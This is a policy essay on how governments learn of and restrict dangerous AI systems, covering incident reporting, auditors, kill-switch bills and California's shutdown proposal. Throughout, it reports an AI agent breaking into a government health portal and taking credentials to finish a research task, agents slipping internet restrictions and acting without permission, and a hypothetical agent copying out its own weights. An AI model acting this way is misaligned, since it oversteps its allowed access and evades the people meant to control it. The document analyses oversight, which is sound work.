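OpenAI had asked the agent how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. The question came from a broad set that OpenAI uses to train models to find and analyse public information, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then got into the Medicare portal, where it ran commands, copied internal files and wrote new ones. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

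The OpenAI model that broke into an Australian government health portal was experimental, and the company never meant to release it. Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the break-in when it happened. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI searched the records of billions of earlier training and test runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare break-in by 12 August.

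OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. OpenAI emailed its notice to an inbox meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email.

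Staff rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the minister said it had no regulatory implications. That was reasonable given the data the agent had taken. But the agent had also got past access controls to finish some desk research, which matters much more for human control. The agency's security staff were checking what the intruder had reached and whether it was still there. The AI Safety Institute was better placed to ask why an agent had done this, but nobody told it for nine days. A government needs a law that makes companies report such incidents, and somebody who will recognise why a report matters.

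### When the clock starts

Of the 84 days, 55 passed before OpenAI documented the break-in and 29 afterwards. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only those 29 days.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). A November 2026 state report, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", recommends cutting the 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters. The table applies both deadlines to the Medicare case, and then to a hypothetical version in which OpenAI noticed the break-in a day after it happened.

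| Case | Discovery | Notice | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 12 August | 10 September | 84 |
| 15-day deadline | 12 August | 27 August | 70 |
| 48-hour deadline | 12 August | 14 August | 57 |
| Next-day discovery, same 29-day wait | 19 June | 18 July | 30 |
| Next-day discovery, 48-hour deadline | 19 June | 21 June | 3 |

The proposed 48-hour deadline would have saved 13 of the 15 days OpenAI took to send the email. Prompt discovery would have saved 54 days, even if OpenAI had taken just as long to send it. The deadline is worth having, but live monitoring of agents would reduce the delay far more.

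A reporting deadline that runs from discovery also gives developers no reason to look for incidents quickly, and it never begins for incidents in old records that a developer doesn't review. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 doesn't define "discover". It is unclear, for example, whether a company has discovered an incident when its software raises an alert that staff misread, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Legislators could require developers to review their agents' activity within a fixed period, and start the deadline when a developer should have known about an incident.

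Neither deadline would have helped Australia much. The break-in injured nobody and probably falls outside SB 53's list of incidents. Developers also send their notices to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the government whose website an agent has entered. The California Legislature's *SB 53* exempts those notices from the state's public records law. The November report recommends that California widen its list of incidents.

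A drawback of very short deadlines is that early reports contain mistakes, but late reports contain them too. After 29 days, OpenAI still said in its email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, the company later said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things. A short early notice, corrected later, would have served Australia better.

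OpenAI now partly agrees. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nine days later, another executive, Chris Lehane, promised that OpenAI would alert Singapore immediately once it was confident that an incident had occurred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that he committed to no deadline and said that some governments want a deep analysis first while others want to know at once. Lehane thinks governments should set their own deadlines, and until they do, OpenAI decides when it is confident enough that an incident has occurred to alert them.

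Incident notices are the most concrete information a government can get, because they describe what an agent did without a tester prompting it, but they also arrive later than any other kind. A rise in their number is hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), but these range from unintended outputs to deliberate misuse. To learn whether agents are getting better at evading control, officials would need to know which barriers the agent passed in each incident, how long it went unnoticed and whether anybody tried to stop it.

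### Developers' own reports

Developers' regular reports can arrive before anything has gone wrong. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its safety framework, and to publish a report on each new model before releasing it. Every three months, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally.

Only the quarterly summary would have covered an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. Officials might have learned from it in spring that OpenAI was running capable agents without its usual safeguards. But it could not have included a break-in that OpenAI had not yet found, and the information in a quarterly summary may be three months old.

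The main weakness of company disclosures is that the company decides what to include. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's report on Stanford's annual AI Index. SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million for each materially false statement about compliance. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty per statement is 0.2% of that revenue.

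Legislators can also question companies directly. On 5 October 2026, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. The council's speaker said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to come only after she threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own’* (2026). She concluded from the executives' answers that none of the companies could quantify the risk of a catastrophe.

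### Employees who speak out

An employee can tell a government what the company leaves out. Some OpenAI staff noticed in late May that agents in training were getting past their limits. A warning to officials then would have come about three weeks before the Medicare break-in. But the company's security responders heard about the behaviour and missed its significance, so a colleague might have missed it too. Reporting would have been simpler after 12 August, when anyone who had seen the security team's findings could have told Australia the next day, four weeks sooner.

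SB 53 bars developers from punishing covered employees who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report. According to Mondaq, once an employee shows in court that the company broke these rules, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. Connecticut has also passed whistleblower protections. California's November report recommends covering contractors and former employees as well. Even so, an employee might not report a break-in at a statistics website if they doubted that it counted as a catastrophic risk.

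Outside evaluators depend on a company's staff to tell them where to look, and dismissals at OpenAI may have discouraged staff from doing so. In early October the company dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

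Insiders' public statements are often forecasts. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the New York council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic scientist, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Officials should take such statements seriously as a sign of what well-informed people believe, but they cannot check the numbers. Whistleblower laws are most useful when they make it safe to hand over documents, because officials can check a test result or a record of what an agent did.

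### Outside auditors

Before June, an auditor could have asked whether OpenAI was watching its internal training runs closely enough to notice a break-in. But in the United States, most rules on outside audits have not yet taken effect. The table draws on a November 2026 survey of the American measures by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, and adds those of the European Union.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it provides |
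|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Incident notices, quarterly risk summaries, whistleblower protection |
| New York, RAISE Act | Passed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Incident notices and safety frameworks much like California's |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Passed in September 2026 | State-certified verifiers and a registry of AI auditors |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Passed; audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
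| EU, AI Act | In force | The European Commission's power to evaluate models |
| White House Accord | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Pledges to monitor models and work with an outside auditor |
| California, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond" | Proposed | 48-hour notices, licensed verifiers, wider whistleblower protection |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Proposed; under revision | Accredited auditors and incident reporting |

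Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). California had earlier considered requiring independent audits from 2030 in a draft of SB 53, but legislators dropped the requirement to meet objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 813 now gives the state until 1 January 2028 to certify organisations that can test frontier models, and the November report recommends making their oversight compulsory. An annual audit can show that a company has no system for catching misbehaving agents, but it is too slow to catch those agents itself.

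The White House Accord came sooner because it isn't legally binding. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed it (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Congress may go further now that Democrats have won both houses in the November elections. One sponsor of the FRONTIER Act is rewriting it to widen incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

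Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and pays it for the work. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts, and Apollo Research's assessment was due to start in November.

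An embedded evaluator with access to the right records could in principle have found the Medicare break-in within days. But nobody can read everything that agents do. A person reading one record a minute during working hours would need more than 8,000 years to read a billion. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, as METR's president told the US Senate in September. An evaluator's time is best spent finding out what those monitors miss. METR's *Updates* describe two such exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Each took three weeks and found new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring.

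### Who pays the auditors and who chooses them

AI companies usually hire their own evaluators and can decline to rehire those whose findings they dislike. At a California Senate hearing in October, Rif Saurous of METR said that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard similar things from evaluators and asks what they avoid saying to keep their access. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares the arrangement to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop for the rating they wanted. Bauer-Kahan and Siegel-Singh spoke to CalMatters for Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

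METR's evidence is significant because METR takes no payment for its risk assessments. It does accept free use of the companies' models, as its *Featured Research* explains. An evaluator that refuses a company's money can still fear losing this access. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to a news item on the California State Senate's *In The News* page.

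Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, and Anthropic says it favours pooled or government funding in the long term. Such funding would stop an evaluator's income from depending on one customer, but a company could still choose the most lenient evaluator the fund supports. California's November report suggests that the state consider having officials assign the work. Auditors could then no longer win business by being lenient, so this change seems more important than the change in funding. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or expertise.

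Having officials assign audits works well only if they have several good auditors to choose from. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, although donors have recently promised it about $71 million. If only three or four organisations can test a frontier model properly, officials will hesitate to revoke one's licence. Auditors' staff may also hope to work for the AI companies later, whoever assigns the audits.

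Access has improved, but companies still grant it voluntarily. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements and without the access a proper evaluation needs, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, four companies let it test internal models and read the models' written reasoning, but they could still approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. California's report proposes requiring companies to give verifiers sufficient access, and verifiers to give the state unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. That would give a government much more of the information the company has.

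Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that without strong legal requirements companies will test for show. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results, which would help with both problems because other experts could then see whether an audit was thorough enough.

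### Government testers

Governments can also test models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have arrangements to evaluate frontier models before release, but neither can force a developer to take part. CAISI works through voluntary agreements (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The UK government said in January 2025 that it intended to give its institute a legal basis, but a year later the country still had no AI-specific law, according to the House of Lords Library.

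They differ more in resources and political support. The British institute has teams working on control and alignment, pays for outside research and builds its own test networks, and its findings have reached the prime minister. CAISI focuses largely on national security risks such as cyberattacks, and industry sources told the *New York Times* in 2026 that the Trump administration had "sidelined" it. Both compete for staff with the companies they test. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, and private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

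Pre-release testing can give a government weeks of warning about a new ability, if the tests find it. It would not have warned Australia about the model that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI never intended to release that model. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate because models can be dangerous while companies are still using them internally. A government tester would need access during training and the right to see models that will never be released.

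The European Commission has more legal authority than either institute. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can fine a developer that refuses access. But the act applies to models that companies put on the EU market, so the Commission might struggle to use these powers on a model that a developer uses only internally.

### Notice of large training runs

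The earliest warning a government could get is notice that a developer is about to train a very large model. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, required such notice for training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed rules requiring regular reports on these runs and on large computing clusters.

The amount of warning depends on the speed of the cluster. One that performs 10¹⁹ useful operations a second needs about 116 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, while one ten times as fast needs less than 12 days. As developers build larger clusters, officials therefore have less time between receiving notice and a model reaching a fixed threshold, unless developers have to report their plans before they start.

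Computing power is a poor guide to a model's abilities, so a notice of this kind mainly helps officials decide where and when to send testers. In the Medicare case, a government could have learned from it that OpenAI was training a large model, which was already widely known. Australia would have had to get that information from the United States.

California's November report recommends collecting figures on how much computing power developers use to automate AI research. These would be more informative than the size of a single run. A sharp rise would show that agents were doing more of a company's own research, close to the servers that hold its models' weights. Officials could then ask how many people were still checking the agents' work.

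## Who could restrict or stop such a system, and how?

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so it had to cut off everyone. The department relied on export control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules for using it (*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, Small Wars Journal, 2026).

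The administration said it acted because someone had got past Fable's safeguards. In *AI #173*, thezvi objects that the demonstration only had Fable find software weaknesses that two other models had found easily. A week later the models were still off because the administration wanted the safeguards fixed first. thezvi thinks Anthropic couldn't do that without badly damaging Fable's ability to write code.

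The dispute was about hacking, not a model that resisted control. But it shows that a government can get a commercial model switched off without a law written for the purpose, if the developer obeys.

### The five powers

Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license the most dangerous systems, limit their autonomy in important roles, halt them, control access to them and require strong security. Governments already hold some of these powers, though often only in part.

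Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before training a model above some threshold. The regulator could refuse, attach conditions or withdraw the licence later. None of the governments in the table below licenses training. China comes closest because companies there generally have to register a generative AI service before offering it to the public. However, its 2023 rules exempt research that never reaches the public. In California, a proposed initiative described by the Legislative Analyst's Office would create a commission to issue and revoke annual certifications. Companies would have to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances.

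In the United States, licensing also raises a constitutional problem, because courts are very suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that the government's export licences for encryption software violated the First Amendment, since programmers use source code to express ideas. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before a new ruling, which left the constitutional question largely unresolved.

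A court might treat model weights differently, because nobody reads them. A permit to run a huge training cluster also looks more like a permit for a chemical plant than one for a newspaper. A licensing law would be easier to defend in court if it covered the training and security of dangerous systems but not the papers that explain how to train them. Barnett's proposal to restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train would be much easier to challenge.

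A limit on autonomy applies to a job, whatever model does it. For example, a law could require a person to approve every order to disconnect part of the power grid. Officials wouldn't need to test whether the system could resist control, because the rule would apply either way. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, but that requirement doesn't apply yet, and the act excludes military systems.

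Sometimes a government wants to give an AI system more autonomy than its developer does. In February 2026, Anthropic asked for a guarantee that the US military would not use Claude in autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the government typically gives to companies it considers extensions of hostile states. The label barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. The government had used a security power as leverage in a contract dispute, and anyone drafting new emergency powers over AI should expect some official to try to use those powers the same way.

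A halt stops development or deployment when worrying capabilities appear. The European Commission has had part of the power to order one since August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. These powers work for models on sale in Europe, but they would do little about a purely internal model, like the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

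Access controls determine who may use a model and for what. To restrict one group of customers without affecting others, a developer must be able to tell them apart. Under the June order, for example, Anthropic could have gone on serving Americans if it had been able to verify nationality. Access controls stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. China has promoted open models, but according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China was considering restrictions on models with advanced capabilities, perhaps including limits on releasing weights.

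Security requirements are meant to prevent the theft of model weights. Bengio and colleagues asked for security that could withstand state-level hackers, but the standard in the EU's code of practice is protection against a non-state team. California makes large developers publish how they protect their weights but sets no security standard. The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, also from the charity, suggests a law that makes companies fix their security before they train more powerful models. The other four powers depend on this one, because an order to the developer can't stop a thief from running a stolen copy.

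| Government | Powers in force, December 2026 | Missing or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission can evaluate models and seek their restriction or recall; developers of the most powerful models must have adequate cybersecurity | No licensing of training; human-oversight duties not yet in application; uncertain reach over internal models |
| US federal government | Export controls, which led to a shutdown in June; voluntary testing | No law written for AI emergencies; AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act not passed |
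| California | Compulsory safety frameworks and incident reports | No shutdown power; the state's November report recommends one |
| UK | Voluntary testing by AISI | No AI-specific statute |
| China | Registration of public generative AI services, and power to suspend them | Limits on advanced models, reportedly under consideration in July |

### Automatic triggers and company promises

Because halts are expensive, officials will face great pressure to wait for more evidence. An automatic trigger would settle the decision in advance. For example, a law could require a developer to stop training once a model passed a stated test, and not resume until an independent tester confirmed that certain safeguards worked.

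The test for when training must stop is hard to write. METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed only in how they scored cheating. If a law had required training to stop at a time horizon of 40 hours, training could have continued under the lowest estimate but not under the other two. Lawmakers would therefore have to specify the scoring method as well as the threshold, and a regulator would have to be able to update both.

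Companies have made similar promises, called if-then commitments, to take a specific safety measure if tests find a specific capability. The measure does not have to be a halt. When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability, it added safeguards and began releasing the model two days later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its if-then commitments, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. One reasonable argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But companies are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close, which is when the new policy no longer promises a pause.

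Companies nonetheless paused development several times later that year. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. In September it paused training of its most capable models because an agent had used a gap in its internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted by thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor, went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. In November, Anthropic postponed its next training run until January.

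These pauses show that companies will sometimes accept a delay when no law requires one. They are much weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year, or stop while it was behind its competitors. OpenAI hoped to train further models from the base of GPT-6.1 Astra, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as a normal part of business. The companies also decided for themselves what to pause and when to resume.

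After the cancellation, thezvi suggested that Anthropic hold back its own next large models until the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or another developer otherwise caught up. A company gives up little by making such a promise while it is ahead, and each company can see whether the other keeps it. The promise becomes harder to keep as more developers join the race. The main advantage of a legal halt over a promise is that it could bind every developer in a country, although foreign developers could continue.

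### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu's bill, H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to restrict, slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability after a "covered incident", such as a system interfering with a shutdown instruction.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the bill's two tests for coverage. The computing used to train the system must have cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days. The department would have to consult the Commerce Department and intelligence officials before ordering a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties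 would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

The penalty for defying an order would be roughly 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest operator the bill covers, which earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For an operator that earned $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the penalty would be about 15% of daily revenue. Such an operator might prefer to pay if it believed that a shutdown would drive its customers to a rival. A penalty set as a share of revenue would be harder for it to absorb.

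If the department applied the revenue test to each system separately, a new model would fall outside the law on the day of its release, however capable it was, because it had earned nothing the year before. A commentary in CyberScoop argues more broadly that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. Both are convenient ways to exempt small companies, but a capability test should be able to bring a system under the law even if it falls below the financial thresholds.

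Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would decide to use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when using it would be justified. The bill gives the decision to the Department of Homeland Security. Its list of incidents partly settles when the switch could be used, but officials would have to guess at a system's goal to apply some of them.

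Deciding what to switch off is harder. A developer might serve one model to millions of people when only a few thousand of them are using it through agents that have gone wrong. Switching off the whole model would also cut off a hospital that relies on it to schedule operations. Some products already allow finer control. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Salesforce says the block holds even if an agent tries to evade it, but this is the vendor's own claim. The department's rules, due 90 days after the bill became law, could require switches at several of these levels. Without them, officials might have to choose in an emergency between turning off the whole model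 and turning off nothing.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. The bill's reporting deadline supports his view. OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on 20 July and shut down the last related model on 29 July. If the bill had applied, the department might not have received a report until 4 August, six days after the emergency ended.

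Thierer's objection is less convincing against the duty to keep a working switch, which would help a developer that acted alone. He fears that such a standard would give companies a "false baseline of safety", and that they would meet the minimum and stop competing to exceed it. This could happen, but OpenAI's slow shutdown in July suggests that a tested minimum would have been better than what one leading company had.

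The switch could also create risks. CyberScoop's commentary warns that compulsory controls may introduce new vulnerabilities, and a criminal who gained control of a shutdown mechanism could disable every business that depended on the model. The commentary also argues that the bill would confirm European fears that Washington can turn off American technology whenever it likes, as Anthropic's foreign customers had already experienced in June. A requirement to warn allied governments and keep essential services running where safe would partly answer this objection.

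The bill's most serious gap is that it excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others. Much of the known misbehaviour of 2026 would fall outside the bill for one of these reasons.

On 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse. His election as chair of the House Democratic caucus gives him more influence over what the next Congress takes up.

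### The FRONTIER Act and the states

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set up federal oversight of frontier developers through audits and incident reports. It grew out of a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published in June. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls the treatment of auditors the draft's best feature. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license auditors to judge whether a company followed its own framework and whether its precautions were adequate. An aide to Trahan said the bill as introduced would make companies do whatever the auditor considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. If the final text does this, an auditor's objection could have much the same effect as a refused licence.

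The dispute is about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That wording doesn't mention shutdown orders, but the act could block California from requiring the audits and prompt incident reports that officials would need to decide when to use the state's proposed shutdown power.

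On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would instead preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, and override weaker ones. A week later, the bill's text had not changed. Lieu also says he would reject a bill that stopped states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

Companies reasonably object to following fifty sets of rules. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that the June draft was worth its three-year block on state laws because it would start building federal institutions quickly. But a block would make more sense once those institutions existed. If Congress overrode state laws first and then failed to fund or use the federal system, nobody could fill the gap for three years.

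Binding rules would be hard to get through Congress. According to 80,000 Hours, Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters might need 40 Republicans in the House and would need 11 in the Senate. 80,000 Hours sees some signs that kill switches could get that much support, but is less sure of this than of support for measures against the theft of model weights. Congress could also attach a provision to a bill that the president needs to sign.

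### California's shutdown proposal

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required the largest developers to have a kill switch. In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies issued their report in November.

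Under the report's plan, the developer would act first. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that each company would prepare containment procedures with its cloud providers for stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would regularly test these procedures and check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy its components to other servers. The state would step in only when the danger was grave and the company couldn't or wouldn't act.

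To order a system restricted or stopped, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that people would lose control of it, UA.News reports. The order would take effect at once, before court review. The developer could challenge it and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order when the immediate danger had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its guidance.

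In a commentary mainly about governors' emergency powers, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that many state laws define a disaster so broadly that a governor could use them against AI, and could then suspend unrelated regulations or commandeer property. It recommends that emergency declarations depend on objective triggers, based on findings by a body independent of the company involved. Under its proposal, a declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would need a new vote and new evidence. The legislature would also list in advance which powers apply to AI incidents.

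Cato's warning has a precedent in the pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. Both changes came after governors had used their emergency powers and opinions about those powers had divided along party lines.

California's proposal is well scoped. It gives officials power over dangerous models rather than over property in general, and judges know how to apply its "least restrictive" test. The conditions for using that power are less clear, because state law doesn't define loss of control and "serious risk" leaves a lot to an official's judgement. The legislature could fix this by listing observable events, such as a model interfering with a shutdown instruction or the discovery of an unauthorised copy, and by requiring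 a licensed verifier to confirm the finding within a day or two of the order.

The proposal also relies on officials to recognise that the danger is over. Cato's 14-day limit would be a good addition, but a legislature may be bad at assessing whether a particular model is safe. A judge could decide on each extension after hearing from the developer and an independent expert, while the legislature reviewed the power itself every few years.

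The US Constitution probably allows officials to act against an AI system before holding a hearing, if the law authorizing them is precise enough. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials close a dangerous mine immediately and hear the owner afterwards, partly because the law set specific criteria for closure. A vague standard for AI would therefore be a legal weakness as well as a political one. An order from a state such as California could also be challenged for cutting off a service nationwide, since it would be hard to shut a model down only for people in that state.

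The report also recommends a power to limit AI that builds its own successors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes this as authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. A cap could slow the arrival of systems too capable to control and give people time to test each generation. It would be hard to draft because every leading developer uses AI to write code, and the law would have to distinguish engineers who use AI as an assistant from those who only approve its work. A limit on the computing power that agents may use for research without human review is probably easier to check than a limit on how much of the reasoning they do.

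None of this is law yet. Legislators could introduce bills starting on 7 December 2026, and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

### An emergency, step by step

Somani and colleagues examine how people would detect a loss-of-control incident, escalate it to decision-makers, and contain and mitigate the damage. Someone would also have to verify the alarm, give the order to restrict or stop the system, and decide when it could run again.

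Suppose an agent inside a Californian AI company gains access to the weights of its own model and starts sending them to an outside hosting company. The AI company has to detect this, because nobody else can see its internal agents, and governments have few independent means of checking. The hosting company might notice something, but it routinely handles large files.

According to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026), OpenAI told 31 members of Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to check whether an automatic alert is real. The company also said it was working towards fully automatic shutdown in cases of severe misalignment.

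Thirty minutes may be too long. The weights of a leading open model take up about one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Over a connection that carries 10¹⁰ bits a second, a copy of that size would leave in

8 × 10¹² / 10¹⁰ = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the copy would take about 22 hours, which would give the engineer plenty of time. The company could also suspend the agent automatically and verify the alarm afterwards. If the alarm were false, the company would lose half an hour of one agent's work. That seems a minor loss in a laboratory, though a hospital might reasonably want a different arrangement.

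Once the engineer confirms the alert, the company has to tell a government. Current California law would give it 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, if there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services. Federal law names no equivalent office. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Practice would reveal problems such as the one in Australia, where OpenAI's warning sat in a public tip inbox for a day and a half.

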